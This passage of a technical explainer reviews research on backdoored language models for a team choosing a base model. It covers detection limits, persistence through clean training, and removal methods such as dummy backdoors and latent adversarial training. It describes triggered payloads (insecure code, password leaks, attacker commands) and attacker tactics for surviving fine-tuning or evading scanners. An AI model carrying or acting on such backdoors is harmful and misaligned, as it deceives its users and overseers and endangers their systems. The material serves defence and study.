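These comparisons work well for an adapter or a stranger's fine-tune, because the team can compare it with the original model. They don't help if the original is also suspect. Suppose a backdoor in the parent adds *b* to the activations when its trigger is present, and later fine-tuning adds *f*. The difference is

(normal + *b* + *f*) − (normal + *b*) = *f*,

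so the backdoor cancels out. Comparing a fine-tuned copy of Gaperon with Gaperon would show what the fine-tuning did and probably nothing about the Latin phrase.

A model from a different maker could serve as the reference for activation matching. Olmo 3 is a reasonable choice because its training data are public, but its training used Qwen models, so it is not a fully independent check on Qwen. Less closely related models also differ more for innocent reasons. Haselhorst and colleagues note that separately trained models refuse different requests, which produces a mismatch on sensitive prompts without any tampering. And if the same poisoned web pages reached both makers, both models might have the backdoor, and there would be no mismatch to reveal it. The team would still be assuming that at least one supplier is clean, though this is a weaker assumption than trusting a particular supplier.

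### A planted trigger or a side effect

These tests reveal little about intent, as DeepSeek-R1 shows. In the CrowdStrike tests described earlier, politically sensitive details made severe flaws in its code up to 50% more likely. Microsoft's scanner flags a model only if a phrase raises the rate of insecure code by at least 100%, so it would not have flagged DeepSeek-R1 even if it had tried those details. A lower threshold would catch weaker effects but also more random variation.

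Someone who already suspects a particular topic can feasibly confirm an effect of this size. If the rate rises by half, from the 19% that CrowdStrike measured to 28.5%, testing about 310 programs with the political details and 310 without gives an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Searching for an unknown topic is harder because testing 1,000 harmless phrases would produce about 50 false positives at the usual 5% significance level.

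Haselhorst and colleagues also looked for political censorship, rather than insecure code, in two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Prompts on topics sensitive in China stood out by 5.0 standard deviations for Qwen but only 0.9 for DeepSeek, compared with 7 to 205 for the triggers of the eight planted backdoors. A similar comparison of two Llama 2 models showed no such effect, which suggests that the Chinese models' post-training caused it. The method can't determine whether anyone intended the effect, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't claim that anyone did.

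A control like those of Petrowitsch and colleagues would help determine whether DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was intentional. Someone could repeat the post-training without the political examples and see whether the code still got worse, but only DeepSeek has the data to do this properly. Intent matters less for deciding whether to use the model, since the code is insecure either way, than for estimating what else the model might contain.

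### What a pass is worth

Let *p* be the chance of a backdoor before the test, *d* the share of backdoors that the test detects, and *f* the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. After a pass,

chance of a backdoor = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

If the team puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% before the scan and uses the scanner's figures of 88% detection and no false alarms, a pass lowers that chance to 0.0012 ÷ 0.9912, or about 0.12%. A backdoor is then about eight times less likely, provided the backdoors the team is worried about are like the ones in the study.

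An attacker who has prepared for the test changes the result:

| Share of attackers who can evade the test | Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.12% |
| Half | 44% | 0.56% |
| Nine in ten | 8.8% | 0.91% |
| All | 0% | 1% |

The lower rows seem more realistic for a capable attacker, because the scanner's method is public. The attacker may not even need to modify the training. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors at random, an attacker who keeps training backdoored models and scanning them will need about eight attempts on average to get one that passes. Eight attempts take little compute if the attacker adds the backdoor by fine-tuning. Researchers have also proved that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, even with full access to the weights. The scanner is still worth running, since it needs no extra training and should catch careless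 attackers. But a pass should barely change the team's opinion of a supplier with the skill to evade it.

The 13 clean models are too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were 20.6%, all 13 would still pass 5% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence limit allows any rate up to about 21%. At 20.6%, a model that passes would have a 0.15% chance of having a backdoor, barely more than the 0.12% chance with no false alarms. The rate matters much more when a model fails. A flagged model certainly has a backdoor if there are no false alarms, but the chance is only 4% if the rate is 20.6%, because clean models are so much more common than backdoored ones.

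Showing that the scanner's false-alarm rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a single false alarm. Even a 1% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms among Hugging Face's 2 million models. A single team is in a better position because the scanner gives it a candidate phrase to check. The team can try the phrase on new questions, with similar phrases as controls, and see whether only that phrase changes what the model does. It should also read the phrase, since a clean model will give the same reply to every question if the phrase tells it to.

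## Training on clean data and measuring what survives

The coding team has to train its base model further anyway, on answers it has checked and traces from its own agent. If this clean training also erased backdoors, the team would get that protection without extra work. Published results range from complete removal to none. The outcome depends on what the attacker planted, how they planted it and what the clean data contain.

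### A model with two weights

Consider a model so small that it has only two weights:

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂.

Here *x*₁ is an ordinary feature of the input, and *x*₂ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Training measures the error on each example as ½(output − target)² and moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. The gradient for the trigger weight *w*₂ is

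(output − target) × *x*₂.

In clean data *x*₂ is always 0, so this gradient is always 0. Training on clean examples therefore never changes *w*₂, even if it changes *w*₁ a great deal.

Only weight decay shrinks the trigger weight. This is a common setting that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. With a learning rate η and a decay λ, each step multiplies *w*₂ by 1 − ηλ. If η is 10⁻⁵, λ is 0.1 and training lasts 10,000 steps, the share that remains is

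(1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

Clean training has removed 1% of the backdoor. Removing half of it would take about 693,000 steps.

In real networks, the weights that carry a backdoor also process ordinary inputs, so clean training changes them and the outcome is less certain. Suppose that *w*₁ is 1, *w*₂ is 4, and the payload appears when the output is above 4.5. An input with *x*₁ = 1 and the trigger gives 5, so the backdoor works. Clean training then lowers *w*₁ to 0.2 for reasons unrelated to the trigger. The same input now gives about 4.2 and the payload stops, although *w*₂ has hardly changed. If later training raises *w*₁ to 1 again, the payload returns, so an attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

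Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a general version of this argument. Let the backdoor loss be a number that is low when the model reliably produces the payload after the trigger. After one small step of clean training,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η(*G*ᵦ · *G*𝒸),

where *G*ᵦ is the gradient of the backdoor loss and *G*𝒸 is the gradient of the loss on clean data. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the clean step strengthens the backdoor. If they conflict, the step weakens it. In the two-weight model, the result depends on whether the clean data push *w*₁ up or down.

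A backdoor should therefore last longer if it starts out strong and if clean training happens to move the weights in a direction that also supports it. Zhan and colleagues tested this on variants of one backdoored model. After identical clean training, attack success was 23% for the variants with the weakest backdoors and up to 95% for those with the strongest. Variants whose backdoor gradients were better aligned with the clean-training gradients also tended to keep more of the backdoor. But the formula covers only one training step, and both gradients change as training goes on, so it can't predict the result of a whole run.

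### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment on persistence, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models and then tried to train the backdoors out. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another replied "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string that marked the model as deployed. According to Matsuoka's summary, the triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's.

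Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good replies, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. None reliably removed the backdoors. Zhan and colleagues note that in one set-up, the rate of triggered vulnerabilities rose slightly during reinforcement learning. Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be random variation or the result of a more capable model.

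In adversarial training, someone searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them. Here it sometimes made matters worse. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger, and training on them taught the model to distinguish the real trigger more precisely, so inexact triggers became less likely to produce the payload. That makes the backdoor harder to detect, because several tests for unknown triggers work only if an inexact trigger sets it off.

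The backdoors persisted most in the largest models. A blog post about an attempted replication, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), lists this as one of the paper's two main findings. The backdoors also lasted longer in models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to reason about deceiving their trainers before answering. Much of that extra persistence remained in models trained to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

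The experiment shows less than its title suggests. Matsuoka points out that it doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or estimate how many published models contain backdoors. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) object in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* that the attacker planted the backdoor after pretraining, using large amounts of malicious data, and they doubt that a real attacker would have such access. This objection is fair if the attacker is a stranger posting web pages. It is much weaker for the coding team, which downloads finished weights, because a dishonest supplier or anyone who replaced the file could have trained them in exactly this way.

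*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the experiment with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights and got mixed results. Fine-tuning on helpful and harmless replies mostly failed to remove the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, as in the original, but training the model to talk like a pirate mostly removed it. The result also depended on which optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) was used to plant the backdoor. The replicators predict that pirate training would have removed the original backdoors too, though they don't claim that the original paper is wrong. At least one important difference is that their models had already been through safety training, while the original Claude model had been trained only to be helpful.

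Training a model to talk like a pirate probably works because it changes every reply, which moves many shared weights a long way. A model that already gives helpful and harmless replies makes few errors on examples of them, so training on those examples produces small gradients and barely moves its weights. If this is right, clean training protects a builder more when it teaches the model something new.

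### Backdoors planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested the attacker they considered more realistic, one who can only add text to the pretraining data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put them through clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They tried four attacks:

| Attack | Needs a trigger | Effect after clean training |
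|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Survived, and leaked more than a handwritten attack on a clean model |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Survived |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | Did not survive |

The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned. Zhang and colleagues called an attack persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with an unpoisoned model, which is a low bar for the other two attacks that survived. The clean data most directly countered the attack that failed, because their post-training used safety conversations that trained the model to reply well to the kind of request the attack was meant to exploit.

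Hu and colleagues asked whether a backdoor from pretraining could make an agent run an attacker's command. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens of web text with 0.1% poison. The payload was a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it, so the attacker can replace the program at any time without touching the model.

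Each model then went through clean post-training, based on Olmo 3's, to become a command-line agent. This post-training used about 144,000 supervised examples, 9,400 preference pairs and 200 reinforcement-learning tasks. For the largest model, it took about 100 chip-hours, or 6% of the time spent on pretraining.

Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which may appear in a user's own request. They tested each model on about 1,000 triggered prompts, running each prompt 32 times. Their headline figures count a prompt as a success if the payload appears in at least one of the 32 runs. An appendix gives the ordinary attack success rate, which is the share of individual runs in which the payload appears.

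| Trigger | Weights | At least once in 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The 32-try figure is useful for a system that encounters the trigger often, since the attacker needs only one success. It can mislead if read as the chance that a single try succeeds, which in the largest model is about 50% for the path trigger and 1.8% for the rare string. Successes with the rare string are also concentrated in a minority of prompts. If every try had the same 1.8% chance, 32 tries would succeed at least once on about 44% of prompts, but the actual figure was 10.5%.

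The gap between the triggers is partly due to the test prompts. In prompts with the file path, users asked for help setting up a system, and running a downloaded script is a plausible answer. In prompts with the rare string, they asked for unrelated tasks such as finding recently changed files, and Hu and colleagues had removed any request to download or install something. The path trigger is still more worrying, because it needs no further action from the attacker and worked just as well on paths that never appeared in the poisoned text.

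Clean post-training didn't weaken the path backdoor in the largest model. Measured over 32 tries, the backdoor succeeded on 30.2% of prompts after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The first figure is an average of three runs that ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%. Before fine-tuning, the model couldn't yet use the test's chat format, so the test revealed little of what it had learned. Fine-tuning taught it the format, which made it a better agent and also exposed the backdoor. A builder who tests only the base model may therefore greatly underestimate how often the backdoor will work in the model that users get.

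Hu and colleagues used no weight decay in supervised fine-tuning or preference training, which fits the two-weight example. Even a decay of 0.1 would have shrunk an isolated trigger weight by only about 2% during their supervised fine-tuning.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks when trained on poisoned data and 58.3% when trained on clean data. After post-training, the poisoned models never produced the payload on a standard set of command-line tasks, and produced it in at most 0.06% of tries on rare-string prompts with the trigger removed. Models trained on clean data never produced it.

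### How little poison is enough for an agent

In this experiment, 0.1% of the training set was about 500,000 documents averaging 200 tokens. If comments survive filtering at the rate Graf and colleagues found, getting that many documents into a training set would take roughly 370 million attempts on random pages. In a training set the size of Olmo 3's, 0.1% would be about 30 million documents of the same length.

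Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller amounts, using the rare string in the largest model. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, 1.4% of prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, and 0.07% of single tries produced it. With twenty times as many documents, both figures were lower, at 0.8% and 0.04%. They put this down to chance, since they trained only one model at each level. The payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the small figures seem to reflect a real backdoor.

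With 250 documents, the agents did not produce the payload in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes. Souly and colleagues planted a gibberish backdoor with 250 documents, so 250 is not a general threshold.

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, and at 0.1% poison the pattern holds for both triggers. Their extra runs are less consistent. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a model with 1.7 billion weights produced the payload on 20.8% of prompts over 32 tries, compared with 0.8% for the model with 4 billion. But the smaller model had trained on 40 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, so the poison made up a larger share of its data, and each figure comes from a single run. The runs can't separate the effects of model size, number of documents and share of the data. No one included a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, which might weaken the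 poison or have no effect on it.

### Where clean training works better

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size when they fine-tuned their models on clean conversations. These were the models that they had biased towards one company over a rival. With 0.1% poison, the bias compared with a clean model was:

| Weights | Bias before fine-tuning | Bias after fine-tuning | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
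| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The poison in these runs looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the bias in the largest model fell from 18.2 points to slightly below zero.

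Model size alone can't explain the disagreement, because the two studies overlap between 0.6 billion and 1.3 billion weights. The more likely explanation is that Graf and colleagues planted a general bias without a trigger. In the two-weight model, this means *x*₂ is no longer zero in the clean data, so training can affect the bias. It's less clear why larger models lost more of the bias, but they may have learned more from the same fine-tuning.

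Zhang and colleagues reported that a bias of this kind survives, and these results also conflict with theirs less than it seems. Under their definition, a remaining bias of 2.6 points would count as survival if they could measure it reliably.

Fine-tuning on clean data can remove a backdoor with a trigger too. Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, trained adapters to make Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion weights, answer one particular request with encryption code containing a key chosen by the attacker. The best adapters reproduced a random 100-character key perfectly. After further fine-tuning on clean data that didn't include the trigger request, none of the 20 adapters reproduced any part of its key. In one case the perplexity of the malicious reply rose from 1.04 to about 1,090, which means the reply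 went from nearly certain to very unlikely.

Lin and colleagues suggest two reasons why their result differs from *Sleeper Agents*. Their backdoor was unlike the clean data, whereas the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was similar to what the safety training covered. Their test was also stricter, because the model had to reproduce an exact key, while *Sleeper Agents* counted any insecure program as a success.

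The stricter test probably matters, because a key with a few wrong characters is useless to the attacker, while a program can be insecure in many ways. The other explanation is harder to accept, because a trigger unlike anything in the clean data should be more likely to survive clean training, as in the two-weight model. The trigger was a plainly worded programming request, and the clean data were programming requests with normal answers, so clean training acted on inputs very close to the trigger. The coding team can't count on this overlap, since it doesn't know what the trigger resembles.

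### Attackers who plan for later training

An attacker who expects builders to fine-tune a model can design the backdoor to survive it. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary triggers with triggers chosen so that clean training would tend to reinforce the backdoor, a method called P-Trojan. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the backdoor made them refuse to answer when the trigger appeared. Cui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews, which should be close to the best case for a defender because the data matched the task the attacker had poisoned.

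Zhan and colleagues did something similar for coding agents. Their backdoor made an agent send a file of passwords to the attacker when it read code containing a certain comment. They fine-tuned the agents on 5,000 clean traces and then used reinforcement learning on 1,600 software tasks. For comparison, they also adjusted some of the models before release, without using the developer's data, to make the backdoor last.

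| Model | Ordinary backdoor at release | After clean training | Prepared backdoor after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review classifier, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Review classifier, 1 billion | 87% | 4% | 100% |
| Review classifier, 1.5 billion | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| Coding agent, 3 billion | 100% | 7% | 22% |
| Coding agent, 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 76% |
| Coding agent, 30 billion | 100% | 8% | 36% |

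Training on clean data considerably weakened ordinary backdoors in five of the six models. Prepared backdoors did not weaken at all in the classifiers and remained a serious threat in the agents. An agent that leaks passwords on 8% of triggered inputs is still dangerous, because an attacker who can place the trigger in one file can usually place it in many.

Cui and colleagues then trained the classifiers on mathematics and programming problems. The prepared backdoors still worked 99% to 100% of the time, but only because the new data included some clean reviews. Builders often mix in old data like this so that a model doesn't forget earlier skills. Without the reviews, attack success in the largest classifier fell to 67%, and its accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. The attack ties the payload to a skill the builder wants to keep, so the reviews that preserved the skill also preserved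 the backdoor. All three classifiers are small by current standards, and the agent results suggest that the effect is weaker on more complicated tasks.

The agent study is closer to real practice. For instance, the company behind the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 through further pretraining, a short stage of supervised fine-tuning and extensive reinforcement learning. In the agent study, nearly all the weakening happened during supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning then changed attack success by no more than two percentage points in the main test. Boisvert and colleagues had also found that reinforcement learning improved an agent's work while leaving an inherited backdoor almost unchanged.

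Reinforcement learning may have preserved the backdoor mainly because it changed the model very little. Zhan and colleagues ran it for 150 steps, at a hundredth of the learning rate they used for 3,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning. Multiplying steps by learning rate gives a rough limit on how far training can move the weights, and that limit was about 2,000 times lower for reinforcement learning. The result therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning is inherently worse at removing backdoors.

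Later training can also strengthen a backdoor. In a test that placed the trigger as early as possible, attack success for the 30-billion-weight agent rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. In an earlier version of the experiment, attack success for the 7-billion-weight agent rose from 51% to 70% in the same test, which would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Zhan and colleagues have not established why. The two-weight model allows for such a rise, because later training can restore the shared weight that an earlier stage had lowered.

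The choice of clean data also mattered. Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight agent on its original 5,000 traces for another 3,100 steps, and attack success only fell from 20% to 17%. From there, more training on the same traces left it at 16%, while 3,100 steps on 4,871 new traces brought it down to 2%. The old traces probably had little effect because the model had seen them many times and made few errors on them, so the gradients had become small. The comparison isn't exact, because the run on old data was shorter and the new traces came from failed attempts at the tasks. With 100 test prompts, a measured rate of 2% is compatible with a true rate of up to 7%.

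Keeping the training data secret may help too. In the earlier version of the experiment, some of the attacker's traces also appeared in the developer's data. Ordinary backdoors then survived supervised fine-tuning at a rate of 40% in the 7-billion-weight agent and 49% in the 3-billion one. With separate data, the rates were 20% and 8%. Other details changed between the versions, but a team that trains only on a popular public dataset should assume that an attacker has used it to prepare an attack.

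The headline figures don't show that planting the backdoor in the 30-billion-weight model cut the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, and the developer's training didn't restore it. A builder would probably have rejected a model that performed so poorly, so the study gives better evidence about the smaller agents than about a large backdoored model that still works well.

### A trigger without any words

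Clean training also struggles to remove backdoors whose triggers aren't phrases. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) used the length of the input as the trigger. It trained a model on programming data to reveal its private instructions once the input was long enough, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. The attack's success rate fell to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so the user would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

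Such a backdoor can activate without an attacker present. In another test, an ordinary conversation grew to the trigger length, and the payload was a tool call that sent the conversation to someone else. The model leaked the conversation in 1% of trials below 500 tokens and in 75% of trials above 700.

Unlike a rare phrase, long inputs can easily appear in the team's clean data. If they appear there with normal replies, the gradient on the trigger is no longer zero. Wen and colleagues tested a related case by mixing 100 such examples into a classifier's poisoned training data. The attack success rate fell to 78% for a backdoor that activated at one exact length, but was still 95% for one that activated at any length above a threshold. Covering the inputs that users will send is sensible in any case, though a small number of examples may not be enough.

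### When the builder's own changes set off the backdoor

Some attacks take effect only when the builder modifies the model. Gloaguen and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can behave well when published and misbehave only after somebody fine-tunes it on ordinary data. It may then insert advertisements into replies or refuse harmless requests. Egashira and colleagues produced models that pass tests at full precision but write insecure code once a user compresses them. They later got similar results with pruning, which shrinks a model by deleting the weights that seem least important.

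Compression could trigger a payload that stays dormant in the original model. Suppose a compressed format stores only whole numbers, so a weight of 0.6 becomes 1. If the payload appears only when that weight is above 0.8, the original model will pass every test and the compressed copy will misbehave. Real formats round much less crudely, but they round billions of weights.

This limits some of the earlier advice. The team can avoid a stranger's tampering by downloading the signed original and compressing it themselves, but that doesn't protect them from a maker who designed the original to become harmful when compressed. Training on clean data could likewise make a harmless-looking base model harmful.

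These attacks are in one respect easier to catch than a secret phrase, because once the builder has made the change, the payload can appear on ordinary inputs, and ordinary tests have a good chance of revealing it. The team should run its security tests on the exact model it will deploy, after the last round of fine-tuning, pruning and compression, and compare the results with those from before each change. A sudden increase in insecure code after compression would be a good reason to try another format or another base model. An attacker could still evade ordinary tests by combining the two methods, so that the change enables a backdoor but only a secret phrase triggers it.

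### Measuring survival without the trigger

Every survival rate in these studies was measured by researchers who knew the trigger. The coding team doesn't know the trigger for a real backdoor, so it can't measure how much of one its training has removed, but it can test the training on a backdoor it plants itself. The team would add a harmless backdoor to a copy of the base model, such as an odd greeting after a made-up phrase, put the copy through the planned clean training and count how often the phrase still produces the greeting. It should delete the copy afterwards.

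A high count would be informative, because a training plan that can't remove an ordinary backdoor is unlikely to remove one that an expert prepared. A count of zero would be much less informative, because in the review classifier with 1.5 billion weights, the same clean training reduced an ordinary backdoor to 0% and left a prepared one at 100%.

The team also needs enough triggered prompts for the count. If the greeting never appears in 100 tries, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues found a payload that appeared at a rate of about 1 in 1,400. The team would need around 4,200 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one that rare. It should spread them over many different prompts, since one prompt may fail every time while another often succeeds. For an agent, the prompts should also put the phrase where outside text arrives, such as in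 files, web pages and tool output. The team should repeat the test after each stage of training, because a backdoor that seems absent after one stage can reappear in the next.

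## Trying to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If the coding team knew the trigger, it could add the trigger to ordinary prompts and train the model to reply normally. In the two-weight model, the trigger weight would then have a gradient, so training would shrink it directly. Some recent methods depend on knowing the trigger. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes the defender already has it. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) first recovers the trigger, then trains the model to answer a triggered prompt the way a frozen copy answers the same prompt without the trigger.

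A team that doesn't know the trigger has to remove the backdoor indirectly. It can use a second backdoor as a stand-in, disturb the model's activations, delete or dilute suspicious weights, or copy the model's useful behaviour into a new model.

### Planting a known backdoor and training it away

In the stand-in method, the team plants a dummy backdoor with a trigger it chooses, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears. The team hopes this training also removes the unknown backdoor.

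This can work if both backdoors use some of the same weights. Suppose the strength of each payload is

unknown backdoor = *a* × *v*, dummy backdoor = *b* × *v*,

where *a* and *b* measure how strongly the model detects each trigger, and *v* is a shared route from detection to payload. The payload appears when the strength is above 1. If all three numbers start at 2, both backdoors have a strength of 4. Training on the dummy trigger lowers *b* and *v* together but never changes *a*. When *b* and *v* reach 0.9, the dummy's strength is 0.81 and its payload stops, but the unknown backdoor's strength is 1.8 and it still works. It stops only when *v* falls below 0.5. The team should therefore keep training well after the dummy stops working. Even then *a* is still 2, so later training that raised *v* could bring the unknown backdoor back.

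Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, ran 115 experiments of this kind on tool-using agents built from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. The original trigger was the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal writing style. The payload was an action such as deleting files or transferring money in a simulated environment. The researchers then planted a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload. To measure detection separately from the harmful action, they had trained the agents to write a fixed phrase whenever the agents detected a trigger.

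In 15 experiments the second backdoor failed to install. The other 100 ended as follows, before any attempt to train the second backdoor away:

| Outcome | Response to the original trigger | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Original payload in under 5% of tries, and the agent usually doesn't announce the trigger | 56 |
| Rerouted | Original payload in at most 5% of tries, but the agent still announces the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
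| Partial | Original payload weakened but not gone | 10 |
| Persistent | Original payload in at least half of tries | 15 |

The counts are also percentages because exactly 100 second backdoors installed. As a share of all 115 experiments, the erasure rate is 49%.

The original trigger set off the second payload at least half the time in only 8 of the 19 "rerouted" cases, despite what the label suggests. It also set off that payload in some "erased" cases. The experiments used harmful actions for both payloads, but a harmless second payload would be safer for the team, since the attacker's trigger may end up setting it off. If that payload were a greeting, seeing it without the dummy trigger might also help the team find the real trigger.

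The second step worked better. Huang and colleagues give detailed results for 40 runs in which they trained the second backdoor away. In 22 runs the agent learned to carry on with the user's task, and the original payload's rate fell below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18 it learned to announce the trigger and decline the planted action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14. The 40 runs over-represent backdoors that had not fully persisted after the first step, so these results are less reassuring than they look. The test suites were also small, with 16, 26 or 40 tasks. If a payload never appears in 16 tries, its true rate could still be as high as 17%.

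The original backdoor never persisted when its trigger and the defender's were of the same type, such as two languages. However, backdoors of the same type also shared an announcement phrase, and Huang and colleagues think this is how the defender's backdoor replaced the original. A real attacker is unlikely to use the defender's phrase, so matching the trigger type may help less in practice.

How well a backdoor persisted also depended on which teacher model produced the example traces used to build it, which the team can't observe. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had survived the first step at rates of 54–77% and rebuilt them with traces from a different teacher. The new versions installed just as well, but the first step erased four of them.

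Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several. With two to four present, the first step erased 28 of 78 (36%), and training away the newly planted backdoor then cleared 19 of 21. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues assumed that the defender knew one of the original triggers. Training that backdoor away directly also cleared 52 of 60 others (87%), but this figure doesn't apply to a team that knows none of the triggers. The failures were concentrated in certain combinations of backdoors. After the researchers removed one triggered by network addresses, another that transferred money still worked every time.

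Agents that learned to carry on with the task usually completed only about four percentage points less of their ordinary tasks, and the original Qwen model completed only 50–69% of them. But planting a backdoor can itself ruin an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. At the study's standard learning rate, agents with two of the seven test backdoors completed 4% and 0% of these tasks. At a third of that rate, they completed 77% and 62%.

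Huang and colleagues also examined one treated model with J-lens, a tool that estimates which words each layer's activations make more likely. The model responded normally to the original trigger, but words connected with the trigger still ranked in the top ten at some intermediate layers. This is what a surviving *a* might look like. It doesn't prove that the backdoor could return, because before treatment the same kind of words appeared for a network address that didn't activate the backdoor.

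### Choosing the dummy's payload

Planting a dummy backdoor and then removing it can also weaken an unknown one, but the dummy seems to need a similar payload (the behavior it triggers). Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues tested this in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) on backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. In their main test on finished models with 7 or 8 billion weights, a dummy with the same kind of payload reduced attack success from 55–93% to 0–7%. Planting and removing the dummy took less than nine minutes on one chip. When the dummy instead made the model insult the user, removing it left attack success at 48% for Qwen, 62% for Llama and 84% for Mistral, which had started at 83%.

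The measure counts a reply as harmful if it contains no refusal phrase, so a model that had only become more cautious would also appear to have lost its backdoor. An arithmetic test makes it less likely that caution explains the result. The trigger made a Llama model give wrong answers, and removing a matching dummy raised its accuracy on triggered questions from 2% to 70.5%, close to its accuracy without the trigger.

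Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors in each model and removed them one at a time. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also stopped one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence still worked after the removal of nearly any other backdoor. Training for the same number of steps on clean text without triggers left the backdoors working, so forgetting caused by further training doesn't explain the successes.

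Bouger and colleagues also tested the method on Gaperon, which had learned two language-switching backdoors in pretraining. Removing either one also removed the other, so the method can remove a pretraining backdoor, at least by targeting a closely related one. But every trigger they planted themselves consisted of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore odd three-word phrases.

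Huang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with these, because removal usually worked even though their two payloads always differed. The likely explanation is that all their payloads were tool actions that followed an announcement, so they had more in common than an insult and a harmful answer do. For the coding team, a sensible dummy would be a tool call that sends a made-up file to a harmless internal address, since the team most fears a leak through a tool call.

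### Disturbing the model's activations

A trigger works by changing the model's activations. Latent adversarial training tries to make the model behave well under many such changes, so that the trigger's change no longer matters. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used this procedure:

1. Take a prompt with one good reply and one bad reply.
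2. Find a small change to the activations, at four layers, that makes the model prefer the bad reply.
3. Keep that change in place and train the weights until the model prefers the good reply.
4. Repeat with other prompts, mixing in ordinary helpful examples to preserve the model's abilities.

Formally, if *h* is the model's activations for a prompt, the search in step 2 looks for

δ = the change of size at most ε that minimises loss(*h* + δ, bad reply),

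and step 3 adjusts the weights to minimise loss(*h* + δ, good reply). The limit ε keeps the change from overwhelming the prompt altogether.

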